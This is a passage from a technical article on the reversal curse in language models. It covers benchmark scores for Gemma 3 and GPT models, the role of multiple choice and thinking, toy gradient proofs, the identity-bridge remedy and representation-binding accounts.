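Google publishes the parameter counts of its Gemma 3 models, so they can be compared by size. In the table, "recall failure" means that a model had encoded a fact but could not recall it even with thinking. The direct and reverse scores are for answers without thinking, and are approximate values calculated from the breakdown of errors. For the five models in the previous table, the same calculation comes within three points of the published scores on encoded facts. All figures are percentages.

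| Gemma 3 size | Not encoded | Recall failure | Direct, all facts | Reverse, all facts | Direct, encoded facts | Reverse, encoded facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 7 | 6 | 35 | 17 |
| 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 24 | 21 | 53 | 36 |
| 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 42 | 39 | 63 | 49 |
| 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 56 | 51 | 72 | 58 |

As models get larger, encoding failures fall steeply, while recall failures rise and then level off. Recall failures therefore grow from 13% of the combined failures in the smallest model to 58% in the largest. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scale improves what a model stores more than what it can access.

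Larger Gemma models do, however, recall a greater share of the facts they encode. Without thinking, the smallest could recall only about 6% of its encoded facts in both directions, and the largest 47%. This improvement is more impressive because the largest had also encoded many facts that the smallest had not, presumably less familiar ones. Recall failures become more common as the models in this series grow mainly because the small models encode so few facts that they could fail to recall.

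As model size increases, the gap between directions widens from about 1 point to about 6 over all facts, but narrows from about 19 points to about 13 over encoded facts. Neither trend is good evidence about reversal. The 1-billion-parameter model fails almost every question, so its gap over all facts can't be large. Its gap over encoded facts is probably too large, because the encoding test requires the same answer as the direct question. Only about 14% of facts pass the test for this model, and those facts are heavily selected for success in the direct direction. This selection weakens as larger models encode more of the facts.

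In the table, reverse accuracy on real facts rises steeply with model size, from 6% to 51%, and direct accuracy rises too. This does not conflict with the flat results on invented facts, because a larger model retains more of its pretraining text, including sentences that state the facts in the reverse direction.

Google and OpenAI do not publish parameter counts for the Gemini and GPT models in this test, so the test cannot extend the comparison to them. Newer versions were not always better either: without thinking, GPT-5.2 knew 57% of the facts, compared with 62% for GPT-5 and 66% for the older GPT-4.1. A search of research preprints found no similar test of models released since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

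### Why the gap is so much smaller than in controlled tests

A gap of 6 to 11 points looks small beside the fine-tuning results, mainly because web text often states a real fact in both orders. The Wikipedia article on Oasis names the band before the club where it first played, but a history of that club, the Boardwalk, could easily name the club first. A model trained on both learns each direction from separate examples, so it can answer the reverse question without inferring "B is A" from "A is B".

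This would also explain why GPT-5 could answer some facts only in reverse. If most texts state a fact in the opposite order from its Wikipedia article, the "reverse" question is the forward one for that fact. Some of these cases must be noise, since a model passes a question with five correct answers out of eight but fails with four. But noise alone should produce about as many failures in one direction as in the other, and GPT-5 failed only the reverse question about twice as often as it failed only the forward one.

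Some reverse questions also include details that make them easier to answer. The film "There's Still Tomorrow" premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, and the direct question asks where it premiered. Because many films premiere at a festival, the reverse question also names the director to narrow the answer to one film: "Which film directed by Paola Cortellesi premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" A model that links Cortellesi to her film could answer this without any link from the festival to the film. The pipeline rejected reverse questions that such details made trivial, but the details in the remaining questions can still help a lot.

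GPT-5's 74% therefore includes facts that the model learned in both orders, facts that it could reach through another clue, and perhaps some that it did reverse. The test cannot separate these, so the score does not measure how often the model can reverse a fact. The gap probably underestimates the effect, since only facts that the training text presents mostly in one order can contribute to it. It does show that the order in which text presents a fact still matters in some of the strongest models available at the start of 2026.

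### Recognizing an answer from a list

Reverse questions are no harder than direct ones when the model can see the answer options. In the multiple-choice version, GPT-5 passed 86.0% of direct questions and 90.7% of reverse ones. Reverse questions were easier for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model without any link from the bassist to the band should fail in both formats. They conclude that the model has learned the association in both directions but has trouble recalling it in one, and in an August 2026 summary for Google Research they called the reversal curse "a recall problem."

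But here too, as with the invented celebrities, a model can check each option in the trained order. Asked which band Bobby Paterson formed, it can take Love and Money, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue in turn and retrieve the bassist of each. Bayes' rule shows why this is enough:

P(A | B) ∝ P(B | A) × P(A)

Here A is a band and B is Paterson. A model with only the forward link can estimate P(B | A), the probability of Paterson given the band, for any band named in the prompt. With four options, it needs four such estimates. Without options, it would have to go through every band it has stored, and there is no obvious way to do that with next-token prediction before producing the first word of the answer.

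Controlled data can separate the two explanations because researchers can choose the direction of the forward link. In the multiple-choice tests in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, always received a description and had to give the name. Its scores differed clearly between name-first and description-first facts.

| Order in training | Score without options | Score with four options |
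|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.6 | 75.4 |
| Description first | 94.2 | 22.3 |

On description-first facts, the model did far worse when given a list of names that included the right one than when given no list. This is hard to explain if the model had stored a two-way association that it could use to recognize the right name. It makes sense if the model starts from the names in the list and tries to retrieve a description for each. That is the direction in which it learned name-first facts, but it is the reverse for description-first facts, so retrieval fails for those.

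The written answers fit this account. When asked to write down a relevant fact before choosing, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model began with a name from the list of options and credited Xavier Pendleton with the underwater symphony "Abyssal Melodies". It then chose Pendleton, although its training documents had named the composer as Uriah Hawthorne, who was also an option. The original chat models also began with a name in 91% to 98% of cases on similar questions about real celebrities, so the habit was not a side effect of fine-tuning on invented people.

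*Delving into the Reversal Curse* also reports evidence from inside the models, using a saliency score for each pair of tokens. The score combines how much one token attends to another with how strongly the model's error depends on that attention. In the middle and later layers of two Llama 2 models, the names influenced the final choice more than the descriptions did, whether the question had one name and four descriptions or one description and four names. Saliency shows where information comes from but not what the model does with it, so this is weaker evidence than the models' test scores.

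The failure was also hard to correct with more training. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed near chance when training increased from 3 to 20 passes over the description-first facts. Adding practice questions and answers about other invented people improved results for those people but not for the original ones.

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* draws nearly the same conclusion as Calderon and colleagues, but a model that had learned only the link from name to description would get the same scores. The models tested were fairly small, and nobody has shown that GPT-5 handles a list of options the same way.

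The multiple-choice scores also depend on how plausible the wrong options are. For example, the fourth option in the question about Paterson is Friends Again, which can't be right because the question describes the band as formed by former members of Friends Again. If reverse questions often have wrong options this weak, that alone could explain why many models scored higher on them than on direct questions.

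Calderon and colleagues may still be right that the reverse association is present for many real facts. If the web states a fact in both orders, the model has probably learned both links, and the weaker one may be enough for it to choose the answer from a list but not to produce it unaided. In that case, though, the model learned the reverse link from text in the reverse order, not by reversing "A is B".

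A better test would leave A out of the prompt and compare the probability the model assigns to A with the probabilities it assigns to similar names, as Berglund and colleagues did for invented people. Calderon and colleagues could not do this for most of the commercial models because their developers do not give access to the probabilities, but it would be possible for Gemma 3.

### How thinking narrows the gap

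A model that thinks before answering could first list possible answers. Asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, for example, it could name famous actors and recall each one's mother until it reached Tom Cruise.

The best evidence for this comes from facts whose order the researchers controlled. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on name-first facts about the invented celebrities. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to teach it to search its own knowledge by thinking. They also trained it to output random names from the set, because names that had appeared only at the start of a document would otherwise have been very unlikely to come up as answers.

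Given a description, the model with thinking named the right person far more often than chance, and more often than models that answered immediately. It did so by proposing names and checking them, not by recalling the name directly from the description. Its accuracy remained well below that of a model with all the facts in the prompt, which Chaudhry and colleagues attribute to the model often misjudging whether a candidate fitted. In a second set of facts, about categories such as dogs and mammals, thinking helped a great deal when a chain of other facts also led to the answer. When the only way to the answer was to reverse a single fact, accuracy was again well below that of a model with the facts in the prompt.

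Calderon and colleagues see the benefits of thinking as more evidence that the problem is recall. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly, and only about 5% to 15% of those they had not encoded. However, the same pattern would appear if the models were proposing candidate answers and checking them. To confirm that Love and Money is the right band, the model has to retrieve its bassist, and in this test a fact counts as encoded exactly when the model can make that kind of retrieval.

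Thinking can also improve recall in ways unrelated to direction. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied models whose thinking can be switched on and off, using two sets of 1,000 short factual questions, most of which need only one fact. The paper does not sort the questions into direct and reverse, so its results only suggest what might be happening on reverse questions.

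Part of the benefit of thinking came from the additional computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length of the text mattered, not just the switch to thinking mode. On the first set, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined. When the model had up to 100 tries per question, no length of filler matched real thinking.

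The content of the thinking accounts for much of the rest. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had written while thinking, deleted any statement that gave away the answer, and put the remaining facts in the prompt with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the benefit. For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal when it had to answer immediately, but when it could think, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. It also answered correctly without thinking when given the list with the tenth king's entry removed, so the related facts had made the missing one easier to retrieve. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming. On a reverse question, facts about Paterson and the other musicians might similarly help the model recall the band, if the weights contain at least a weak link in that direction.

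Models often list candidate answers without special training. Gekhman and colleagues noticed this when they read a model's thinking, which also contained recalled facts and plans for web searches that the model could not run. But Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that four models trained to think did not, by default, think in the way that best helped them recall facts. Telling them to think step by step helped, although such models do not need this instruction in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on factual questions also improved their recall.

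This may be why thinking narrows the gap more in some models than in others. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, it reduced the gap to about 2 points in GPT-5 and both Gemini 3 models. In GPT-4.1, which is not trained to think and wrote out steps only because it was prompted to, the gap fell from 8.5 points to 7.2. Thinking did not narrow the gap in any of the Gemma 3 models. These models differ in both size and training, so the comparison cannot show which matters more. It is possible that larger models get better at working around the curse while their weights remain just as one-directional.

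The workaround depends on the model recalling correct facts along the way. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 samples of thinking per question. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of the samples with no false statements led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Models invent more facts on harder questions, which explains some of the difference, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared samples for the same question. An invented fact is especially damaging when a model proposes candidates and then checks them, because it can make a wrong candidate pass. Llama 2 made this mistake when it credited Pendleton with Hawthorne's symphony and then chose him for that reason.

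## Explanations from how training updates the weights

Each training step changes a model's weights so that it predicts the training text a little better. Berglund and colleagues briefly sketched how this could produce the reversal curse. When a model trains on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", the update may change its representation of Barrington to include information about the film. They call the update "myopic" because it depends only on how well the model predicted the film from the name, and not on whether the model will later have to say who directed the film. The update therefore may not add information about Barrington to the representation of the film, even though it would make sense to do so.

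They cite two lines of research as circumstantial evidence. Mor Geva and colleagues described certain layers of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, as storing facts as key-value pairs. When the input matches the key for Barrington, the layer adds the value for the film to its output. Kevin Meng and colleagues developed a way to edit a single fact in a model's weights, and found that editing the fact in one direction did not change it in the other.

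Pretraining might have taught a model to store facts symmetrically, since people often write them in both orders. Each update on "A is B" would then also strengthen "B is A". Berglund and colleagues say their argument does not rule this out, although they saw no sign of it in their experiments.

### One fact and one matrix

A very small model makes the argument precise. Each token v has an input vector e_v, for when it appears in the prompt, and an output vector u_v, for when it is a possible answer. Both are lists of d numbers, where d is the model's width. A d × d matrix of weights, W, connects them, and the score of answer v given prompt x is

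s(v | x) = u_v · W e_x

The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds the results, so it is large when the vectors point the same way. The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. An answer therefore becomes more probable when its score rises relative to the others.

Training on "A is B" means reducing −log p(B | A). One gradient step of size η changes the matrix by

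ΔW = η (u_B − ū) e_Aᵀ

where ū is the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The product u_B e_Aᵀ is a key-value pair of the kind Geva and colleagues described, with A as the key and B as the value. Subtracting ū lowers the scores of other answers. Early in training, when the model spreads its probability over thousands of tokens, ū is close to zero and can be ignored.

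If all the vectors have length 1, the forward score rises by

Δs(B | A) ≈ η (u_B · u_B)(e_A · e_A) = η

and the reverse score changes by

Δs(A | B) ≈ η (u_A · u_B)(e_A · e_B)

A training step on "A is B" changes the score for "B is A" by the change in the forward score multiplied by two similarities, one between the output vectors of A and B and one between their input vectors. If either similarity is zero, the step doesn't change the reverse score.

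When d is large, random directions in d-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. Their dot product averages zero and is typically about 1/√d in size, so the product of two such dot products is about 1/d. At a width of 1,000, roughly that of the smallest GPT-3 model in the celebrity experiment, a step that raises the forward score by 1 changes the reverse score by about 0.001. At a width of 12,000, roughly that of the largest, the change is less than 0.0001. If the input and output vectors are independent, the change is as likely to be negative as positive. Some models use the same vector for both, which makes the change η(e_A · e_B)². This is never negative, but it still averages only η/d.

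Learning a fact well might raise its forward score by about 10 in total. The reverse score would change by about 0.01 in the narrow model and 0.001 in the wide one. A single run of the GPT-3 test could reliably detect only a gap of about 1.7 or more, which is over a hundred times the larger of these changes. The flat results therefore match the calculation, but they cannot confirm that learning the forward direction changes the reverse score less in wider models.

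Training on other facts would also obscure the effect. Each fact changes the reverse score of every other pair by a random amount of about 1/d for the same gain in its own forward score. For N facts, these changes add up to about √N/d. With 30 facts, this noise is over five times the average contribution from the fact being reversed, even when the model uses the same vectors for input and output.

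### When the vectors are not random

The 1/d estimate assumes that A and B are single tokens with fixed, unrelated vectors, that training changes only W, and that the words between A and B have no effect. None of these assumptions holds in real models.

The reverse score would rise more if A and B had similar vectors. With a similarity of 0.5 in both input and output, it would rise a quarter as fast as the forward score. This would not be enough for the model to answer the reverse question, because another name C would also gain η(u_C · u_B)(e_A · e_B). The right name gets ahead only if its output vector is more similar to B's than the other names' vectors are. Pretraining may give people's names similar vectors, but there is no reason to expect it to make an invented director especially similar to her invented film.

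The curse would disappear if W were symmetric and each token had one vector, because e_A · W e_B would then equal e_B · W e_A. But such a model would also infer "mammals are dogs" from "dogs are mammals". In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to a loss function that treats both orders alike, so they analyze ordinary next-token prediction.

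### Proofs for two small models

The simpler of the two models in the paper is the one-matrix model with a single, fixed, random vector for each token. The training data consist of pairs, such as authors and their books. The model sees every pair but one in both orders, which gives it many examples of the general pattern. It sees the remaining pair only as x₁ followed by y₁, and the test is to predict x₁ from y₁. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

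L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

Here L(t) is the average training loss at time t, and L_rev(t) is the loss on the reversed pair. The exponent ε can be as close to zero as desired if the model is wide enough. For example, if ε is 0.01 and the training loss has fallen to a millionth of its initial value, the reverse loss must still be at least 87% of its initial value. The result also covers a pretrained model that can already reverse other facts, provided its initial predictions for the new facts are nearly uniform.

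The bound gets tighter as the model gets wider, which agrees with the toy calculation that width does not help. But the proof requires an enormous width, more than a quadrillion dimensions for just 10 pairs and a vocabulary of 20 tokens. Zhu and colleagues report that in their experiments, the width only needed to be on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

Their other model is a transformer with one attention layer, the component that combines information from earlier tokens. Each sentence has three tokens, as in "A → B" or its reverse, "B ← A". The vectors for different tokens are exactly perpendicular. Zhu and colleagues show that the relevant weights form a table with a row for each entity in the prompt and a column for each possible answer. Training on "A → B" raises the entry in row A, column B, and slightly lowers the rest of row A. Row B does not change. The forward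 probability therefore approaches 1, while the reverse probability never exceeds 1/M, where M is the vocabulary size.

Jeon and colleagues give a shorter proof for a sentence with two tokens, A followed by B. B is never an input during training, so the training loss doesn't depend on the weights that apply when B is the input. Those weights stay at zero, and the reverse probability stays at exactly 1/M. They also trained a one-layer GPT-2-style network on sequences of up to 40 tokens, each containing one pair in a fixed order. It scored at least 99.8% in the forward direction and 0.00% in reverse at every length.

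The table model explains why seeing other facts in both orders did not help in the celebrity experiment or with made-up codes. Each row learns separately, so learning one pair cannot affect another. However, this also means that the network the theorem describes can only memorize and cannot learn a general rule. Its predictions do not depend on the relation token, so it cannot distinguish "B →" from "B ←", let alone learn that one relation is the inverse of the other.

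### Tests in deeper networks

Zhu and colleagues tested their theory on a 24-layer network with the GPT-2 design, which they trained from scratch on 340 three-token sentences. The training set contained both orders for 140 pairs and only one order for 60. After 3,000 passes through the data, the network predicted the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than a uniform guess on the missing reversals. Networks with 12 and 48 layers also failed, as did networks with narrower vectors, different vocabulary sizes, or entities made of two or three tokens.

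The researchers then measured how strongly the 24-layer network linked each entity to its partner. For the 60 one-way pairs, the links were strong in the trained order and close to zero in the reverse order, as in the table model. The vectors of different entities were also nearly perpendicular after training, even when the width was much smaller than the vocabulary. The main assumption of the toy calculation therefore held without the researchers imposing it. This is not surprising, since they had paired the entities at random and nothing in the data made one entity resemble another.

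They also tested chaining instead of reversal, this time with some entities that did resemble each other. Networks that learned "A → B" and "B → C" separately could not go directly from A to C when the tokens were unrelated. They succeeded when the three entities shared a token, as in "A7", "B7" and "C7". A network could do this just by copying the number, so it may not have chained the facts. Still, the result supports the toy model's prediction that a resemblance specific to the right entities makes a difference. The curse remained in the reversal tests with longer names, where entities could also share tokens, but apparently not in a way that identified the right partner.

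Larger pretrained networks mostly behave the same way. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3.5 4B on facts from three datasets, stated in one order. Reverse accuracy was mostly below 4%. The exceptions were Llama 3.1's scores of 6.9% and 15.9% on celebrities and their parents, which are real facts that may have been in its pretraining data.

### A deep network that did reverse facts

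Deep networks can sometimes avoid the reversal curse without training on the reversed facts. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer networks with 206 million parameters on 1,000 invented families, each with ten members who shared a family name. For half of the families, the training text contained all 36 facts about who was whose husband, wife, parent, child or sibling. For the other half, it left out the 12 facts that name a mother or father. The networks had to infer those from facts in the opposite direction, which name a parent's son or daughter.

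The researchers trained 27 networks, varying the random seed and the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights toward zero throughout training. All 27 learned the training facts perfectly. Networks with weight decay below 1 consistently did poorly on the missing facts. At higher values, some networks answered almost all of the questions correctly, while others still failed. Kim and colleagues examined one network that scored above 98% and another that scored below 40%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among the three people in a family who fit a given relation.

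These data should make the reverse direction easier to learn than the toy model's data do. The shared family name narrows the answer to ten people. Each person also appears in several facts, sometimes before the relation word and sometimes after it, so training does change the weights that apply when B is the input. The 500 complete families show how parents and children correspond. In the successful network, a matrix that described "husband" also described "wife" when the researchers swapped its rows and columns, so the same pattern worked in both directions.

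Weight decay alone does not explain the family networks' success. Zhu and colleagues' networks failed with a weight decay of 0.9 and a learning rate about 33 times higher than the family networks used. Both groups used an optimizer that shrinks the weights at each step by the product of these two settings, so the weights shrank more per step in the networks that failed than in any of the family networks. The structure of the family data probably mattered too.

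### Why "Alice is Alice" can help

Gradient descent can favor shared patterns even without weight decay. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this tendency to explain both the curse and a possible remedy. Their one-layer transformer receives a name and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband", and predicts another name. As in real attention layers, its main matrix is the product of two other matrices, which training adjusts separately.

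Many settings of the weights would fit the same training facts. According to an earlier theorem that Ma and colleagues rely on, gradient descent on such a product tends toward the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm that gives every correct answer a fixed lead over the other answers. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its independent directions. Minimizing it favors matrices built from a few shared patterns.

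The essence of the proof can be seen in the four weights that connect one couple:

| | Alice as input | Bob as input |
|---|---|---|
| Alice as output | f | g |
| Bob as output | l | m |

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" requires l to be at least 1. The reverse question depends on g. The nuclear norm of this small matrix is

√(f² + g² + l² + m² + 2|fm − gl|)

If l = 1 and f = m = 0, the norm equals 1 + |g|, which is smallest at g = 0. A reverse link would increase the norm without improving any prediction in training. Ma and colleagues prove that, for the full model with two or more couples, training on forward facts alone leaves the entire reverse block of the matrix at zero if the minimization problem has a single solution. The model then gives every possible wife the same score when asked for Bob's wife.

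The remedy, which Ma and colleagues call the identity bridge, is to add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". They contain no information about who is married to whom, but they require f and m to be at least 1. With f = l = m = 1, the norm becomes

√(3 + g² + 2|1 − g|)

This is about 2.24 at g = 0 but only 2 at g = 1. Setting g to 1 makes the two rows identical, so one pattern accounts for all four weights. Gradient descent therefore produces the reverse link even though no training sentence required it. The full proof, which handles all the couples at once, shows that Bob's link to Alice becomes stronger than his links to the other possible wives, but not that it reaches 1.

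The model must also avoid answering that Bob's wife is Bob, which is a risk because m is large too. The proof prevents this by making the vector for "wife" the exact opposite of the vector for "husband". Training raises the scores of all the husbands when the relation is "husband", so the opposite vector lowers them when the relation is "wife". Ma and colleagues justify this choice by analogy with word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". The theorem therefore assumes that the model already represents the relations as inverses, and explains only how it could link the two names.

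The result also depends on the matrix being a product. Zhu and colleagues treat it as a single set of weights, and gradient descent then tends to minimize the sum of the squared entries instead. In the example, that sum is 3 + g², which is smallest at g = 0, so the identity sentences would not help. Both analyses predict the curse after forward-only training, but they differ on whether it can be removed without reversed facts.

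### The identity bridge in a pretrained model

Ma and colleagues first checked the theorem on a one-layer transformer with ten pairs. It learned all ten reversals with the identity data and none without it. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 100 couples made by pairing real names at random. The model's reverse accuracy stayed around 0% with forward facts alone but rose to about 50% with a version of the identity bridge. Results for parents and children were similar. A random guess among 100 names would be right 1% of the time.

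The simple identity sentences did not work on this model. After training on "The name of Alice is Alice", it never learned to reverse the facts. The successful version used these questions and answers:

- "The name of Alice's husband is?" Bob. (Repeated six times.)
- "The wife of Alice's husband is?" Alice.
- "The name of Bob is?" Bob.

Ma and colleagues prove that, in the one-layer model, this version leads to the same minimization problem as the original, because the vector for "Alice's husband" is the sum of the vectors for "Alice" and "husband". The theorem therefore can't explain why one version works in Llama and the other does not.

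The successful version also includes a larger hint, because it trains the model to answer "Alice" to a question that asks about a wife but never mentions Bob. To name Bob's wife, the model must still connect Bob with "Alice's husband". This counts as a reversal under Berglund and colleagues' definition, since no training sentence goes from Bob to Alice. But people rarely write that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, so the result is weak evidence about what a larger model would learn from ordinary text.

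Accuracy varied widely with name length and weight decay. It was close to 100% when the names were single-token numbers, about 50% for ordinary two-token names, and 10% for three-token names. Longer names depart further from the one-token theory, but they may also be harder to represent consistently, which a rival explanation proposes as the cause of the curse. Reverse accuracy was 12% with weight decay set to 0.15, 55% at 0.30, and 33% at 0.45. Ma and colleagues note that moderate weight decay should help, since it too favors a small nuclear norm.

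The most common obstacle was copying. Within a few training steps, the model learned to answer "The wife of Bob is?" with "Bob", an easy rule to pick up from the question about Alice's husband. This habit faded, then slowly returned as training continued. The researchers also kept the sentences about each couple in the same batch, which would not normally happen in pretraining.

### Depth and size

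The one-layer results are special cases of a formula that Jeon and colleagues use in their analysis of masked models. Let L_fwd and L_rev be the losses on the forward and reverse questions. A gradient step of size η on the forward loss changes the reverse loss by

ΔL_rev ≈ −η (∇L_fwd · ∇L_rev)

Each gradient, written with ∇, lists how much a loss would change if each weight increased slightly. The formula holds for small steps in a smooth network of any depth. The model gets better at the reverse question only if the two gradients point in similar directions.

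In the table model, the two gradients involve different rows, so their product is exactly zero. In a deep network, the two questions use many of the same weights, so the product can be positive, negative or zero. The proofs therefore do not carry over to deep networks. Zhu and colleagues leave the extension to several layers for future work, and Jeon and colleagues do the same for how the effects in their one-layer model would combine across layers.

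To measure the influence of training examples in large models, Roger Grosse and colleagues used a method that estimates a similar product of gradients, adjusted for the curvature of the loss. They found that examples in the opposite order had weak influence, which suggests that the two gradients overlap little even in deep networks after ordinary pretraining.

None of these accounts predicts that more parameters alone would remove the curse. In the toy model, training on "A is B" affects "B is A" even less when the network is wider. In the one-layer transformers, the reverse link is zero at any width the theorems cover. Neither the sketch by Berglund and colleagues nor a related explanation, which attributes the curse to which tokens a model must predict, involves size. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, increasing the depth from 12 to 48 layers made no difference.

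The possible exception is a model that has learned to store facts symmetrically. A larger model might be more likely to learn to do this, and the family networks show that a deep transformer can. But those networks all had the same number of parameters, and whether they succeeded could depend on the random seed. Ma and colleagues tested only one size of pretrained model, so their experiments cannot show whether scale makes the identity bridge more effective.

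Researchers could test the predictions about size more directly by measuring the overlap between the two gradients for the same invented facts in models of different widths. This could reveal a trend too small to appear in the probabilities of 30 names. Jeon and colleagues have already measured this overlap in masked models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

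## Explanations from how entities are represented

The one-matrix model gives every entity a single vector. A real language model builds a representation of Daphne Barrington from several tokens when it reads her name, and it must produce those tokens one at a time when her name is the answer. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute the curse to this difference. They argue that a transformer fails to connect the representation of Barrington it forms when reading her name with the one it uses to predict her name, so what it learns about one is unavailable to the other.

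In cognitive science and neuroscience, the binding problem is the question of how a brain combines information from different places into one object or idea. Wang and Sun distinguish two kinds of binding. Perceptual binding joins raw inputs into a concept, and language models do this well. By the last token of a name, the lower layers have combined "Daphne" and "Barrington" into a representation of one person. Conceptual binding joins what a mind has learned about that person in different contexts, and Wang and Sun argue that transformers fail at this.

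### One vector per entity

To test the idea, they replaced names with a single trainable vector for each entity and each relation. A fact consisted of a subject, a relation and an object, and there were six pairs of inverse relations, such as "wife" and "husband". They split the entities into a learning group of 2,500 to 100,000 and a test group three-fifths as large. The training data included every fact about the learning group in both directions, but each fact about the test group in only one direction, chosen at random. They then tested the model on the missing direction.

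The researchers measured performance by mean reciprocal rank. For each question, they ranked all the entities by the network's scores and divided 1 by the rank of the correct one, so first place counts as 1, second as 0.5 and tenth as 0.1. The average over all questions is 1 for a perfect network and about 0.002 or less for a random ordering of this many entities. The networks were ordinary transformers with the GPT-2 architecture.

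| Layers | 2,500 learning entities | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.823 | 0.861 | 0.947 | 0.964 |
| 6 | 0.890 | 0.858 | 0.951 | 0.861 |
| 12 | 0.810 | 0.878 | 0.951 | 0.960 |
| 18 | 0.823 | 0.850 | 0.944 | 0.975 |

Even the lowest score, 0.810, means that the right entity ranked first for at least 62% of the questions, because a question adds at most 0.5 when the right entity ranks lower. The scores are slightly inflated, since the researchers reported the best test result from any point in training. They still show that next-token prediction in an ordinary transformer can produce reversal. More examples mostly improved the scores, while more layers made no consistent difference.

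### The same facts with names

Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first and last name, using 50,000 learning entities. Each token belonged to ten entities, but no two entities had the same pair. Ordinary transformers now scored 0.0% in reverse, whatever their depth. They failed whether or not each token had the same vector as input and as output. Sharing a vector links a token's two roles, but here an entity is a pair of tokens, each of which also belongs to nine other entities.

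Wang and Sun propose two causes, one of which is inconsistency in how a model represents an entity. When a model reads a name, it forms a representation of the entity in the lower layers, at the name's last token. When it is about to produce the same name, it forms the representation in the upper layers, at the token before the name. A transformer's design does not require these representations to match. A person who reads about the host of the 2024 Olympics and about the center of the French Revolution connects both to Paris, but a model may build representations that have little in common.

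The other cause, entanglement, concerns different entities that the model fails to keep apart. Suppose that a person's name activates a layer's hidden units with strengths α, and that a matrix of weights V turns these into the person's representation, a = Vα. Another person has activations β and representation b = Vβ. Let g_a and g_b be the gradients of the loss with respect to the two representations. To lower the loss, a should move against g_a. But training can change a only by changing V, and both people use V. A gradient step of size η on both gives

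ΔV = −η (g_a αᵀ + g_b βᵀ)

and the first person's representation therefore moves by

Δa = ΔV α = −η (α · α) g_a − η (α · β) g_b

The first term is the change due to the first person's facts. The second is the change due to the other person's facts, scaled by the overlap between the two sets of activations. If both sets have length 1 and their overlap is 0.3, a fact about Daphne Barrett changes the representation of Daphne Barrington 30% as much as it changes Barrett's own. Similar names tend to produce overlapping activations, even though they aren't evidence that two people have anything else in common.

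Overlap could help in the toy gradient derivation, where only a similarity between A and B could let learning in one direction transfer to the other. The two accounts are compatible because the harmful overlap is between people unrelated to the fact. The calculation holds the activations constant and covers a single layer. In a deep network, the activations depend on lower layers, which mix concepts in the same way, so Wang and Sun expect the distortions to accumulate with depth.

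### Predicting concepts instead of words

To test whether these causes matter, Wang and Sun built a network that avoids the first. It follows the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. In this design, a network predicts a representation of the missing content rather than the content itself. A recognition module turns each name into one vector. A semantic module takes the vectors for the subject and the relation and predicts the vector for the object. Training pulls the prediction toward the recognition module's vector for the correct entity and away from its vectors for other entities in the same batch. An entity therefore has the same representation whether the network reads it or predicts it.

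This network could reverse facts about entities with two-token names. The table gives its mean reciprocal rank, averaged over three runs, with the total number of layers in parentheses.

| Recognition layers | Equal number of semantic layers | Three times as many | Six times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 (2) | 0.594 (4) | 0.573 (7) |
| 2 | 0.814 (4) | 0.565 (8) | 0.402 (14) |
| 3 | 0.533 (6) | 0.371 (12) | 0.230 (21) |

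The network only had to predict a vector close to the correct one, which is easier than writing out a name. This is still a fairer test of reversal than multiple choice, because the network predicts from B before any comparison with the candidates and so cannot succeed by trying each candidate in the trained order.

Scores fell as the network got deeper, which fits the idea that entanglement builds up from layer to layer. They also fell when more entities shared each token. With 20 entities per token instead of 10, the scores of some deeper networks dropped to nearly zero. Depth did not cause this decline when each entity had its own vector, so the difficulty of training deep networks does not fully explain it.

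Increasing the width from 768 to 1,280 improved the scores only a little, while adding a memory layer improved them much more. A memory layer is very wide, but each input activates only a few of its units, so in this experiment each name in effect got its own trainable vector. The layer had about 61.4 million parameters, almost the same number as two ordinary layers of width 1,280, so extra capacity does not explain the improvement. Ordinary transformers with a memory layer still failed, which suggests that removing entanglement does not help while the representations remain inconsistent.

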